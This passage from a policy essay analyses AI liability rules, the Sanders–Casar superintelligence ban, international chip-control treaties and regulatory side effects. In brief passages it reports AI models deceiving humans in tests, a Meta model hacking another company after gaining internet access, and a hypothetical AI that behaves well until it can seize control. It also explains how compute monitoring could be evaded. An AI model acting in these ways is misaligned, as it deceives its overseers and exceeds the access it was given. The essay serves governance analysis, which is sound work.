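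Shavell concludes that liability is appropriate for the risks behind typical lawsuits, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. By the same reasoning, liability is appropriate for many everyday harms from AI but is a poor main defence against a catastrophe, mainly because no developer could pay for the damage.

### A developer that cannot pay

Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. Its developer has $100 billion in assets and can't lose more than that, so the developer's expected loss is only $100 million.

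The developer could halve the risk by spending $300 million. The reduction would be worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the developer, so a developer that cares only about its own losses won't spend the money. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Shavell (1986) proves in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that the problem is less severe under negligence. A developer that takes proper care escapes liability completely under negligence, while under strict liability proper care only makes a payment less likely. A developer with $400 billion in assets that skips the precaution expects to lose $400 million under either rule. Taking the precaution costs it $300 million under negligence but $500 million under strict liability, because it still faces half of the original risk.

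| Developer's assets | Takes the precaution under strict liability? | Takes it under negligence? |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | No | No |
| $400 billion | No | Yes |
| $700 billion | Yes | Yes |

A developer's stock market value may overstate what it could pay in damages, because a catastrophe would probably destroy much of that value. Weil points out in Noema that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care whether the harm grows.

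Making other companies liable too, such as a parent company or a major lender, would put more money within reach. If a cloud provider with $600 billion in assets shared the liability, the two companies together would gain $350 million from the precaution and would have reason to pay for it. The provider could refuse to run a model it thought unsafe. But it might also turn away harmless small developers because checking them would cost more than their business was worth.

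Another remedy in Shavell's 2005 survey is a tax equal to the expected harm. A developer that could never pay $1 trillion in damages could pay a $1 billion tax, and it would take the precaution to cut that tax by $500 million. But officials would have to estimate the 0.1 percent chance of the harm, which would be as hard for them as for the FRONTIER Act's verifiers.

### Punitive damages for near misses

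In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, through a form of punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's loss. If a model caused an accident that revealed the risk of a much larger one, the court would add a charge for the larger harm, which would be too great for anyone to pay for if it happened.

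In the example, the developer would not pay for $900 million of the $1 billion in expected harm. Suppose the same weakness also has a 5 percent chance of causing a limited accident with $10 million in damage. If a court would award $18 billion in punitive damages for that accident, the developer's expected payment is 5 percent of that, or $900 million. A precaution that halves both risks would now save the developer about $500 million, so the developer would spend the $300 million it costs.

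The scheme fails if near misses are too rare. If the limited accident had only a 0.5 percent chance, the charge would have to be $180 billion, which the developer couldn't pay either. With these figures, near misses have to be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter disasters that happen without smaller incidents first. An AI that behaved well until it could seize control would be an example.

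Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A filter that blocked small accidents would save the developer $900 million in expected charges even if it did nothing about the larger danger. This objection came up in an online discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. One reply was that the charge should depend heavily on how far preventing the small harm also prevents the large one. This rule is sensible, but a jury would find it very hard to apply.

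US law would have to change as well. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation will satisfy the Constitution. The award in the example is 1,800 times the compensation. Congress could authorise such awards, but judges might still strike them down.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could instead require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. Weil's proposals include insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College's (2026) summary for a talk he gave in February.

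If the 0.1 percent risk were annual, a fair premium for $1 trillion of cover would be $1 billion a year, or $500 million with the precaution. If the insurer can check that the developer has taken it, the discount more than covers the precaution's $300 million cost. But if the insurer can't check, the premium is the same with or without the precaution, and a fully insured developer loses nothing in an accident. In Shavell's 1986 model, the developer then takes no care, which is worse than if it had no insurance and feared for its own assets. A real company would also fear for its reputation, but the insurance would still weaken its incentive to take care.

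Insurers have sometimes been good safety inspectors. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers sent engineers to examine their customers' boilers. Those insurers had many explosions to learn from, but insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to help them set premiums or decide which precautions deserve a discount.

Nobody could sell $1 trillion of cover anyway. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had roughly $700 billion in capital in 2024, and they needed it to cover hurricanes and earthquakes too. A more realistic requirement of $10 billion would barely change the behaviour of a company that already has $100 billion to lose. It would matter more for a small developer with few assets, which would have to pay for some of the risk it creates or stay out of the business.

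### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without protection from ruinous lawsuits. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the companies' liability. Operators bought $60 million of private insurance, the most they could get, and the government promised up to $500 million more.

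The industry has since replaced most of the government's share. Each large reactor site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Above that, the companies owe nothing, and Congress has committed to considering further compensation. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, so the layers above private insurance remain untested.

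Applying this scheme to AI would guarantee victims some money quickly, but the cap would weaken the developer's incentive to reduce risk. With liability capped at $16 billion, halving the risk would save the developer in the example only $8 million, compared with $50 million without a cap.

Sharing the cost of accidents does give nuclear operators a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they set up an institute that inspects member plants and compares their safety. AI companies could do the same, but even five developers with $100 billion each would together gain only $250 million from the $300 million precaution. They might also want protection from antitrust law before cooperating so closely, and some senators oppose giving them that protection.

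Federal regulators license each nuclear reactor and dictate many of its precautions, so nuclear safety has never depended mainly on the Price-Anderson Act, which deals with compensation. An AI law that adopted the Act's liability cap without the licensing would shield developers from lawsuits and leave the public less protected than before.

### Whether existing law is enough for now

Dean Ball's draft federal law, published on Hyperdimensional, relies on existing common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, to compensate people for harm from AI. He argues that AI developers are already more accountable than internet companies were, because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. He thinks existing liability law will probably serve well for the next few years, though it may need major changes later. For three years, his draft would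 also bar certain state laws aimed at AI, such as those on algorithmic pricing and mental health.

Ball's argument is strong for harms that courts can repair. Judges can adapt old principles to new products without predicting the technology, and a mistaken ruling in one state doesn't bind the others. A judge can also issue an injunction to stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt, so the usual objection that courts act only afterwards is not quite true. But someone outside the company has to know about the danger and persuade the judge that it threatens them, which is unlikely for a model that the company uses only in-house.

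Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability in the long run. In an article with two colleagues, Ramakrishnan treats liability mostly as a stopgap until there is regulation. Weil replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. In a later article, Ramakrishnan calls for government or neutral experts to check developers' precautions in advance.

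Using both rules and liability seems better than using either alone. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that joint use is generally best when regulators know too little and injurers may escape paying for the harm they cause. In the example, a rule could require the $300 million precaution, while the threat of lawsuits would encourage smaller precautions that no official had thought of. If complying with the rule were a complete defence, injurers would lose the incentive to take those smaller precautions.

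### The cases and bills of 2026

The best-known lawsuits against AI developers concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and treated the app as a product for some of those claims. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others. The settlement avoided an appellate ruling that could have guided other courts. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide.

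Conditions in these cases are favourable for liability, since the families could identify the chatbot and the defendants could afford to pay. Even so, the plaintiffs have to prove that the chatbot contributed to the death, which is hard when a teenager was already unwell. The cases offer little evidence about how courts would deal with a disaster that killed thousands.

Several federal proposals would extend liability. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced around the start of October. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the bill covers both criminal and civil liability for hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could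 hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, which is close to a negligence standard. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would also be liable.

The bill would also let federal and state attorneys general sue to block attempted offences, so they could sometimes act before any damage occurs. Murphy said company heads should face prison. Criminal penalties are one of Shavell's remedies for injurers who can't pay, because an executive can fear prison even if the company has little money. But if the chance of an accident is 0.1 percent, the threat may seem remote.

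Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, is much broader. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that people could sue developers for negligence or breach of warranty, or under strict liability. They could claim for financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and developers couldn't use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. A company that substantially modified a model would count as a developer. Grande's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026) reports that a House Democrat released another draft on 7 October to make it easier to sue developers.

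Other senators have discussed a duty of care that would not depend on a victim suing. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If it also displaced state liability law, developers would have less reason to take precautions the Secretary hadn't asked about.

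## Deciding how severe the rule should be

Damages and fines leave a developer free to take a risk and pay for it afterwards. Legislators who think nobody should take a particular risk can raise the penalty until no company would choose to pay it, or forbid the work before it becomes dangerous. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act does both, and it is the most severe AI bill now before Congress. Some critics of such measures worry about lost profits and delayed medicines, and also argue that the powers needed to stop advanced AI everywhere could themselves lead to a catastrophe.

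### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

The three main parts of the Sanders and Casar bill (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House) would last for different lengths of time.

| Part | What it would do | How long it would last |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop anyone from training or modifying systems at or above 10^25 operations, or deploying unreleased ones | Until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued safety rules |
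| Licensing | Require federal approval for companies that build or sell advanced AI, and for each system before deployment | Starts when the pause ends |
| Prohibition | Forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence | Permanent |

The department would approve a company by granting it a charter, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Congress could pass the licensing part alone. The department would then review new systems without first stopping everyone's training.

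HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that the permanent prohibition would also cover owning or funding superintelligence. An investor could therefore break the law without writing any code. Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that only Congress could lift the prohibition.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill on 3 September and introducing it on 23 September. The first summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later press release (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*) describes a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only equalled human experts would no longer count as superintelligence based on its performance alone, but it would still count if it could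 disempower humanity.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists these as deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying their own functions. This ban could take effect much sooner than the one on superintelligence itself, because Apollo Research and OpenAI had already found covert behaviour in tests of o3, a model from 2025. A chatbot that bluffs at poker also deceives humans, so officials would have to decide how much deception counts. A strict answer might outlaw models that millions of people already use.

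The department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Company decision-makers and outsiders who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. Other employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. The company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which, according to MeriTalk, would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

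### How long the pause could last

The pause would end only after an event that nobody can date in advance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a much smaller agency, gives a rough idea of how long it could take. Congress created it in July 2010, it opened a year later, and the Senate confirmed its first director in July 2013. Large departments also rarely fill every post, so "fully staffed" would need a definition.

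The president would appoint the department's head and could therefore influence how long the pause lasts. A president who disliked the pause could fill the posts quickly and have the department issue weak rules, while one who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty. Sanders's data center bill has a similar weakness. Under the U.S. Senate text, the moratorium would end when a new law "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", and people could argue for years about whether a law does that.

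Existing chatbots could mostly stay available during the pause. But developers could not modify models above the threshold, which might prevent them from retraining one to fix a safety flaw. The pause would need an exception for such repairs, and officials would have to check that companies weren't using it to make their models more capable.

### The case for severity

Most safety rules improve by trial and error. After an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause and regulators change the rules. This has made flying very safe, but it depends on someone surviving to learn from each failure. If an AI system killed everyone or took permanent control, nobody could correct the rule that had allowed it.

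A mild rule may only postpone such a failure. Suppose each new generation of models has a 2 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. Over 20 generations, the total risk is

1 − 0.98^20 = 0.33

or 33 percent. A rule that halves the risk of each generation still leaves a total of 18 percent. Stopping after three generations limits the total to 6 percent, even if nobody makes the models any safer. The calculation assumes that the risk per generation stays constant. If developers learn to make each generation safer than the last, a mild rule may be enough. If greater capability makes each generation more dangerous, the mild rule will do even worse than these figures suggest.

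Developers can also absorb ordinary fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, disobeying an emergency order for a year would cost up to $3.65 billion. A company that expected to gain $100 billion by being first could pay that and keep most of the gain. Its executives can't treat 20 years in prison or the end of the company as a business expense.

But even these penalties might not deter someone who expected superintelligence to put them beyond the reach of the law. This is a reason to stop the training run itself, while officials can still find the computers and switch them off. It is also a reason to set the limit well below the level that anyone considers dangerous, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

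The sponsors add that companies have had their chance to regulate themselves. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. According to MeriTalk, Sanders's office cited incidents at Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. In one, a Meta model hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access. These incidents show that companies sometimes lose control of their models, but because everyone recovered, the incidents are weaker evidence about irreversible disasters.

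Sanders warned of an event on the scale of Chernobyl, but the Soviet Union could evacuate the area and other countries could learn from the accident. A risk of more Chernobyls would justify strict regulation. The case for stopping development altogether is much stronger if humanity couldn't survive the worst outcome.

Some people in the industry fear exactly that. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who supports the bill, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity", Cappelletti reported. Dario Amodei told a United Nations security briefing that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Amodei's statement is compatible with much milder rules, because a company head can take a risk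 seriously and still think careful development is the best response.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence everywhere

A pause in one country may move some research abroad, so the bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without such an agreement. Congress could meet their objection with a pause that begins only when China accepts the same limit, but that would let the Chinese government decide when the pause starts.

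MIRI's technical governance team has drafted a treaty of this kind, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Members would also move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (roughly $500,000 worth) into registered, monitored facilities. People could keep using existing models.

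The limit on unregistered clusters is low so that they can't quickly reach the limit on training. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Better training methods would let them produce a more dangerous model in that time, so the treaty would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. If a country refused to join and built dangerous AI anyway, the members could sabotage its projects or, as a last resort, destroy its hardware.

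The treaty is more severe than the Sanders and Casar bill in most respects. Its training limit is one-tenth as high, it covers research as well as training, and it raises the possibility of force against outsiders. These features follow from the premise that one successful project anywhere could kill everyone. If that is true, stopping nine projects out of ten may not prevent the disaster, because the tenth could still cause it.

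### How severe controls could cause a catastrophe

Critics of worldwide chip controls reply that whoever ran them would have enormous power. Companies, scientists and armies increasingly depend on AI chips, so an authority that decides who may use the chips has influence over all of them. It would also need enough force to overcome any country that resisted, and inspectors with access to private computers. A government that gained control of this authority could deny computing power to its opponents and use its own AI systems to watch them, and it might become impossible to remove.

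The people who set up the controls need not intend any of this. They might design the system for a careful, democratic government, and an authoritarian one might later inherit it. The critics consider this especially likely now because democracy is weakening in many countries. Some also think that a permanent tyranny could be worse than human extinction, because billions of people might suffer under it with no escape.

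This argument applies most strongly to control of the world's chips. The Sanders and Casar bill wouldn't go that far, but it would let a presidential appointee shut down models and decide which AI companies may operate. A president could use this power against a company whose chatbot criticised the government, and justify it with a safety concern that outsiders couldn't check. Checking was already difficult in the Fable 5 case. Courts would limit such abuse only if they could examine the evidence quickly.

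Most of the critics accept some controls, generally including export controls and rules that make cloud providers identify large customers. They object that the danger grows as controls become more severe, so supporters should count that danger against the rule instead of assuming that a slower pace is always safer.

### Why AI chips are not like uranium

Supporters of severe controls often point out that governments already restrict uranium, and few people consider this tyrannical. In large quantities, uranium is mainly used to generate electricity and make bombs. Reactors usually run on fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically need about 90 percent. Inspectors can measure this percentage and visit the few plants that enrich uranium, without having to watch the millions of people who use the electricity.

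Governments can control uranium without restricting electricity, which has far more uses. They can't separate dangerous uses of AI from harmless ones this way, because the same chip can forecast the weather, search for a new drug or train a dangerous model. To find out what a chip is being used for, an inspector has to learn something about what it is computing, and that may reveal a company's secrets or a person's private conversations.

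The comparison also shows the limits of inspection. North Korea joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, left it in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A chip treaty with similar gaps might not prevent a catastrophe, and closing those gaps might require a far more intrusive treaty.

Chemicals may be a better comparison. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make medicines, plastics and pesticides. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous substances and requires countries to declare plants that make large amounts of certain chemicals. Inspectors visit some of these plants under rules that protect trade secrets. So countries can monitor a general-purpose technology without controlling everyone who uses it, though advanced AI might give its owner more power than any chemical plant does.

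### Whether the controls could be narrower

The critics doubt that anyone can identify the dangerous uses of chips while protecting the privacy of everyone else. They are probably right about a rule on uses, because an inspector can't recognise an attempt to design a weapon without seeing the content. A limit on the size of training runs requires much less information.

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such a limit. Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the weights it was training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the company would have to match each one to a declared training run. The company would then repeat small parts of the run to prove that its description was true. These checks could take place on the company's premises, so inspectors would not need to take away the weights or the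 data.

Suppose a country has a million registered chips, and a company secretly uses 3,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who sample 1,000 chips have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 3,000. If the run used only 300 chips, inspectors would have to sample about 10,000 for the same chance.

This method works only if nobody has tampered with the chips, and it can't find smuggled chips that are missing from the register. It also measures only size, so it could support the bill's 10^25 limit, but inspectors looking for deception or skill with weapons would have to test the models themselves.

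An inspector who reads a chip's fingerprint learns something about that one chip. Some engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews their licence. This would make the limit easier to enforce, but it would also let the authority switch off the chips used by a newspaper or a rival country, so the critics' argument is much stronger against this design.

Supporters also reply that very large training runs need very large data centers, of which there are few. The 30,000 chips that could reach 10^26 FLOP in 96 days would use about 42 megawatts including cooling, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. Inspectors could inspect only sites of that size.

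| Limit on training | Chips needed to reach it in 96 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 | 42 megawatts |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,000 | 4.2 megawatts |
| 10^24 FLOP | 300 | 0.42 megawatts |

This reply is convincing at 10^26 FLOP but much less so at 10^24, because 300 chips could fit in one room. Better training methods would also push governments towards the lower limits, so a permanent rule that at first covered only a few conspicuous data centers could eventually require inspections of ordinary offices.

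A third reply is to share control among several countries, so that no single government could abuse it. Sanders compares this to nuclear arms control under Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Cappelletti. Their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a useful precedent for limited inspection. American inspectors stationed outside a Soviet missile factory could X-ray certain large containers leaving the site to check for banned missiles, without seeing everything that happened inside the factory.

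Shared control would make it harder for one ruler to seize the system. However, the United States and China could agree to protect each other's governments while denying advanced AI to everyone else, and smaller countries could do little to resist. If each member could veto an inspection, the system would be harder to abuse but might fail to stop a dangerous project in time.

### Weighing one catastrophe against another

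Invented numbers help to show what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that without severe controls there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone. The controls reduce this to 4 percent but add a 5 percent chance of permanent tyranny. If tyranny is k times as bad as the catastrophe, the expected losses are

Without controls: 0.10

With controls: 0.04 + 0.05 × k

If the two outcomes are equally bad, k is 1 and the controls reduce the expected loss from 0.10 to 0.09. If tyranny is 1.5 times as bad, they increase it to 0.115. The controls break even when k is 0.06 / 0.05, or 1.2, so people who agree on every probability could still disagree about the rule.

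Small changes to the other numbers also matter.

| Assumption | Catastrophe risk removed | Tyranny risk added | Controls are worthwhile if tyranny is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 points | 5 points | 1.2 times as bad |
| Shared control halves the added tyranny risk | 6 points | 2.5 points | 2.4 times as bad |
| Other countries continue, so the controls achieve less | 2 points | 5 points | 0.4 times as bad |
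| The original catastrophe risk is only 1 percent, and falls to 0.4 | 0.6 points | 5 points | 0.12 times as bad |

The last row shows why so much of the debate is about the chance of catastrophe without controls. Someone who puts that chance at 1 percent will reject the controls under almost any view of how bad tyranny would be. If the chance were 50 percent and the controls cut it to 20 percent, the controls would be worthwhile unless tyranny was more than six times as bad as extinction. No experiment or past accident can settle which figure is closest, and people who study AI risk give estimates that differ at least this much.

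The two sides also disagree about what would happen without the controls. Casar's press release warns of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans", and a company or government that built it first might seize power more easily than any chip authority could. Suppose the chance of such a tyranny is 3 percent without the controls, and the controls would prevent it. Since the controls create a 5 percent risk of tyranny themselves, they would raise the total risk by only 2 points, and would be worthwhile if tyranny is less than three times as bad as the catastrophe. The critics could answer that the chip authority would have the best access to advanced AI, so the controls might not prevent this kind of tyranny at all.

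A severe rule has to be better than a milder rule, not just better than doing nothing. Suppose a mild rule reduces the catastrophe risk from 10 to 7 percent and adds half a point of tyranny risk. If both outcomes are equally bad, the total risk is 7.5 percent, compared with 9 percent under the severe controls, so the mild rule is better even though it prevents fewer AI catastrophes. But if it reduced the catastrophe risk only to 9.5 percent, the total would be 10 percent and the severe controls would be better. Supporters of the ban believe that mild rules reduce the risk by about this little. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risk, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

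Finally, the risk of tyranny depends on how long the powers last. If severe controls carry a 0.5 percent chance of permanent tyranny each year, the total risk is about 1 percent for a two-year pause, 5 percent for a ten-year regime and 14 percent for a thirty-year regime. A short pause looks much safer than permanent control, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe only if people use the time to make AI safer or to agree on better rules. Supporters of a permanent ban doubt that a few years would be enough. If the critics are right that a government would be unlikely to give up such powers, even a temporary pause could carry much of the risk of a permanent ban.

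## Predicting side effects before the rule is passed

A side effect is any result of a rule, good or bad, that its drafters did not intend. The worst one that critics predict from AI rules is a permanent tyranny, but smaller ones are much more likely. For instance, a company may move its safety researchers onto paperwork, or its customers may switch to a model that the rule doesn't cover. A drafter who expects such a response can often rewrite the clause that would cause it.

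Most predictions of side effects come from essays and online debates. California's SB 53 has been in effect for less than a year, so the best measurements come mainly from Europe's privacy law and Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023.

### Why critics expect AI rules to misfire

Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, expects legislators to use fear of AI to advance their own projects because of the incentives they face. Tabarrok argues that politicians answer to voters in one country until the next election, while most victims of a global catastrophe would be foreigners or people not yet born. Well-organised groups, such as copyright holders and drivers' unions, influence legislators more than the general public does, and governments also want AI for their armies. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that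 superhuman AI could threaten human existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to study the environmental effects of projects before approving them. Environmentalists campaigned successfully for such laws around 1970. He says the Act now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar and wind farms, so it delays projects that would reduce carbon emissions.

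Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in the comments that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but want to try anyway because they think unregulated AI is even more dangerous. Another commenter objected that companies look no further than the next quarter's profits. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects what they can sell a company for today. A retiring farmer, for example, has a reason not to exhaust the soil. But this only discourages harm that the company expects to pay for, and it wouldn't expect to pay for a global catastrophe.

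Tabarrok's argument is a good reason to distrust any draft rule, but it doesn't show which clause will cause problems. Kokotajlo prefers specific rules, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, and wouldn't campaign for "more regulation" in general. Judging a specific rule requires equally specific predictions about its effects.

### Safety staff working on the wrong problem

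The online essay *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* presents its predictions as short stories. In one, a safety researcher wants to keep investigating a new model's unexplored capabilities. Her manager orders her to work only on the model's trouble recognising people with facial tattoos or heavy piercings, because the regulator won't approve the release until the company fixes this. Everyone at the company knows the regulator's standards are out of date.

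When the same people do both, required work takes priority over useful but optional work. If compliance occupies 15 members of a 50-person safety team, the team has 30 percent less time for its own research unless the company hires replacements. A large developer can afford replacements, but few people have the skills, so it may hire them away from a university or the regulator.

University research offers a rough parallel. In 2012 the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US universities and research agencies, surveyed more than 13,000 scientists with federal grants. On average, they estimated that 42 percent of their time on those projects went to administrative requirements, including proposals and reports. Some of this paperwork protects patients or prevents fraud. The survey shows that requirements can take up a lot of experts' time, but it didn't measure how much good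 research they prevent.

An AI regulator is more likely than an aviation regulator to require the wrong work, because AI researchers disagree about what makes a model safe, while engineers largely agree on what makes an aircraft safe. This weakens the analogy that defenders of regulation draw with aviation, where engineers spend much of their time satisfying regulators and flying is extremely safe. The least effort should be wasted under laws like SB 53, which let the company choose its own tests, and the most under laws that list tests in detail. A drafter who wants a list could let companies replace an outdated test if they explain why the new one is better.

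### An advantage for large companies

Many compliance costs are about the same for a small company as for a large one. A $5 million cost is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year and 10 percent for one that earns $50 million. *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns legislators against "regulatory moats", which protect established companies from new competitors.

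Large companies may also find officials easier to deal with. In another of the essay's stories, a regulator approves huge computing jobs for big AI companies and defence contractors but turns down a small group that wants to study how models work. The officials had designed their forms around large companies' requests and already knew those companies.

The best evidence on this comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. It restricts what companies may do with personal data, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from 2016 to 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by about a third within a year. The number of new apps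 per quarter fell by 47.2 percent.

The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within about a year fell by nearly as much. Developers can't predict which apps will be popular, so a cost that halves the number of attempts also removes nearly half of the successes. Janßen and colleagues used an economic model of the app market to estimate that, in the long run, consumers would lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps. That figure doesn't count the value of better privacy.

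Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 Google announced a minimum technical standard for apps, then carried out its first major purge of outdated ones. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on one day in March 2018, two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the number in its store fell by only about 3 percent between the second and third quarters of 2018.

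This objection is strong against the figure for apps that left, but weaker against the figure for new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps fell by half in Apple's store too. Even so, developers may have been running out of ideas for apps. The GDPR covers any app with European users, wherever its developer is based, so there was no obvious group of unaffected apps to use as a comparison.

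A survey of 650 German app developers is more direct evidence, though it left out anyone who had already quit. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which outside suppliers more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They visited the sites throughout 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the number of links between websites and suppliers had fallen by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to keep their largest suppliers, especially Google and Facebook, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 percent.

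Both changes had disappeared by the end of the year, except in advertising, where concentration was still 6.3 percent higher. The use of suppliers had been growing for more than a decade, so ordinary growth may have hidden a lasting effect of the law.

The AI laws in the United States exempt small developers from their heaviest duties, which spares them much of the direct cost. But the websites in the study chose suppliers they trusted to keep them out of trouble, and AI customers might do the same. A hospital might prefer a developer with an audited safety framework to a smaller one that the law exempts, and the smaller developer would then lose customers because of its exemption.

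Some people would welcome a more concentrated industry, because officials can supervise three developers more easily than thirty. Kokotajlo is more worried that large companies will shape the rules, so that a supposed pause ends up exempting the companies that most need to pause. He says disillusionment about this was part of why he left OpenAI.

### Research moving abroad

In the essay's most dramatic story, a frightening film leads the United States to shut down its AI companies and ban connecting more than a handful of advanced chips. Some researchers leave for India and Australia, while China continues developing AI. Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as before, but the work takes place in countries that care less about safety. According to the essay, this exact sequence is unlikely, but a law passed out of fear could lead to something similar.

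For comparison, in August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated that American research in the field then fell 35 to 40 percent below its expected level. It recovered after about two years, mainly through scientists at leading universities and those with foreign partners. So the limit slowed the work until researchers found other money and other places to do it. A ban on the research itself might have had a larger effect.

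AI researchers can move abroad as easily as biologists, but a large training run also needs a data center, a power supply and thousands of chips. Export controls keep those chips out of some countries. A law can also apply to any product offered in a market, wherever its developer is based, as the GDPR does. A developer that moves abroad still has to comply with such a law or give up its customers in that market.

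Johnson and colleagues found that websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more suppliers than websites with a large share, perhaps because fines depend on worldwide revenue. If a company earns 5 percent of its revenue in Europe, a fine of 4 percent of its worldwide revenue would take four fifths of what it earns there in a year. If a small market passed an AI law with similar fines, some developers might leave, and people who live there would lose access to their models.

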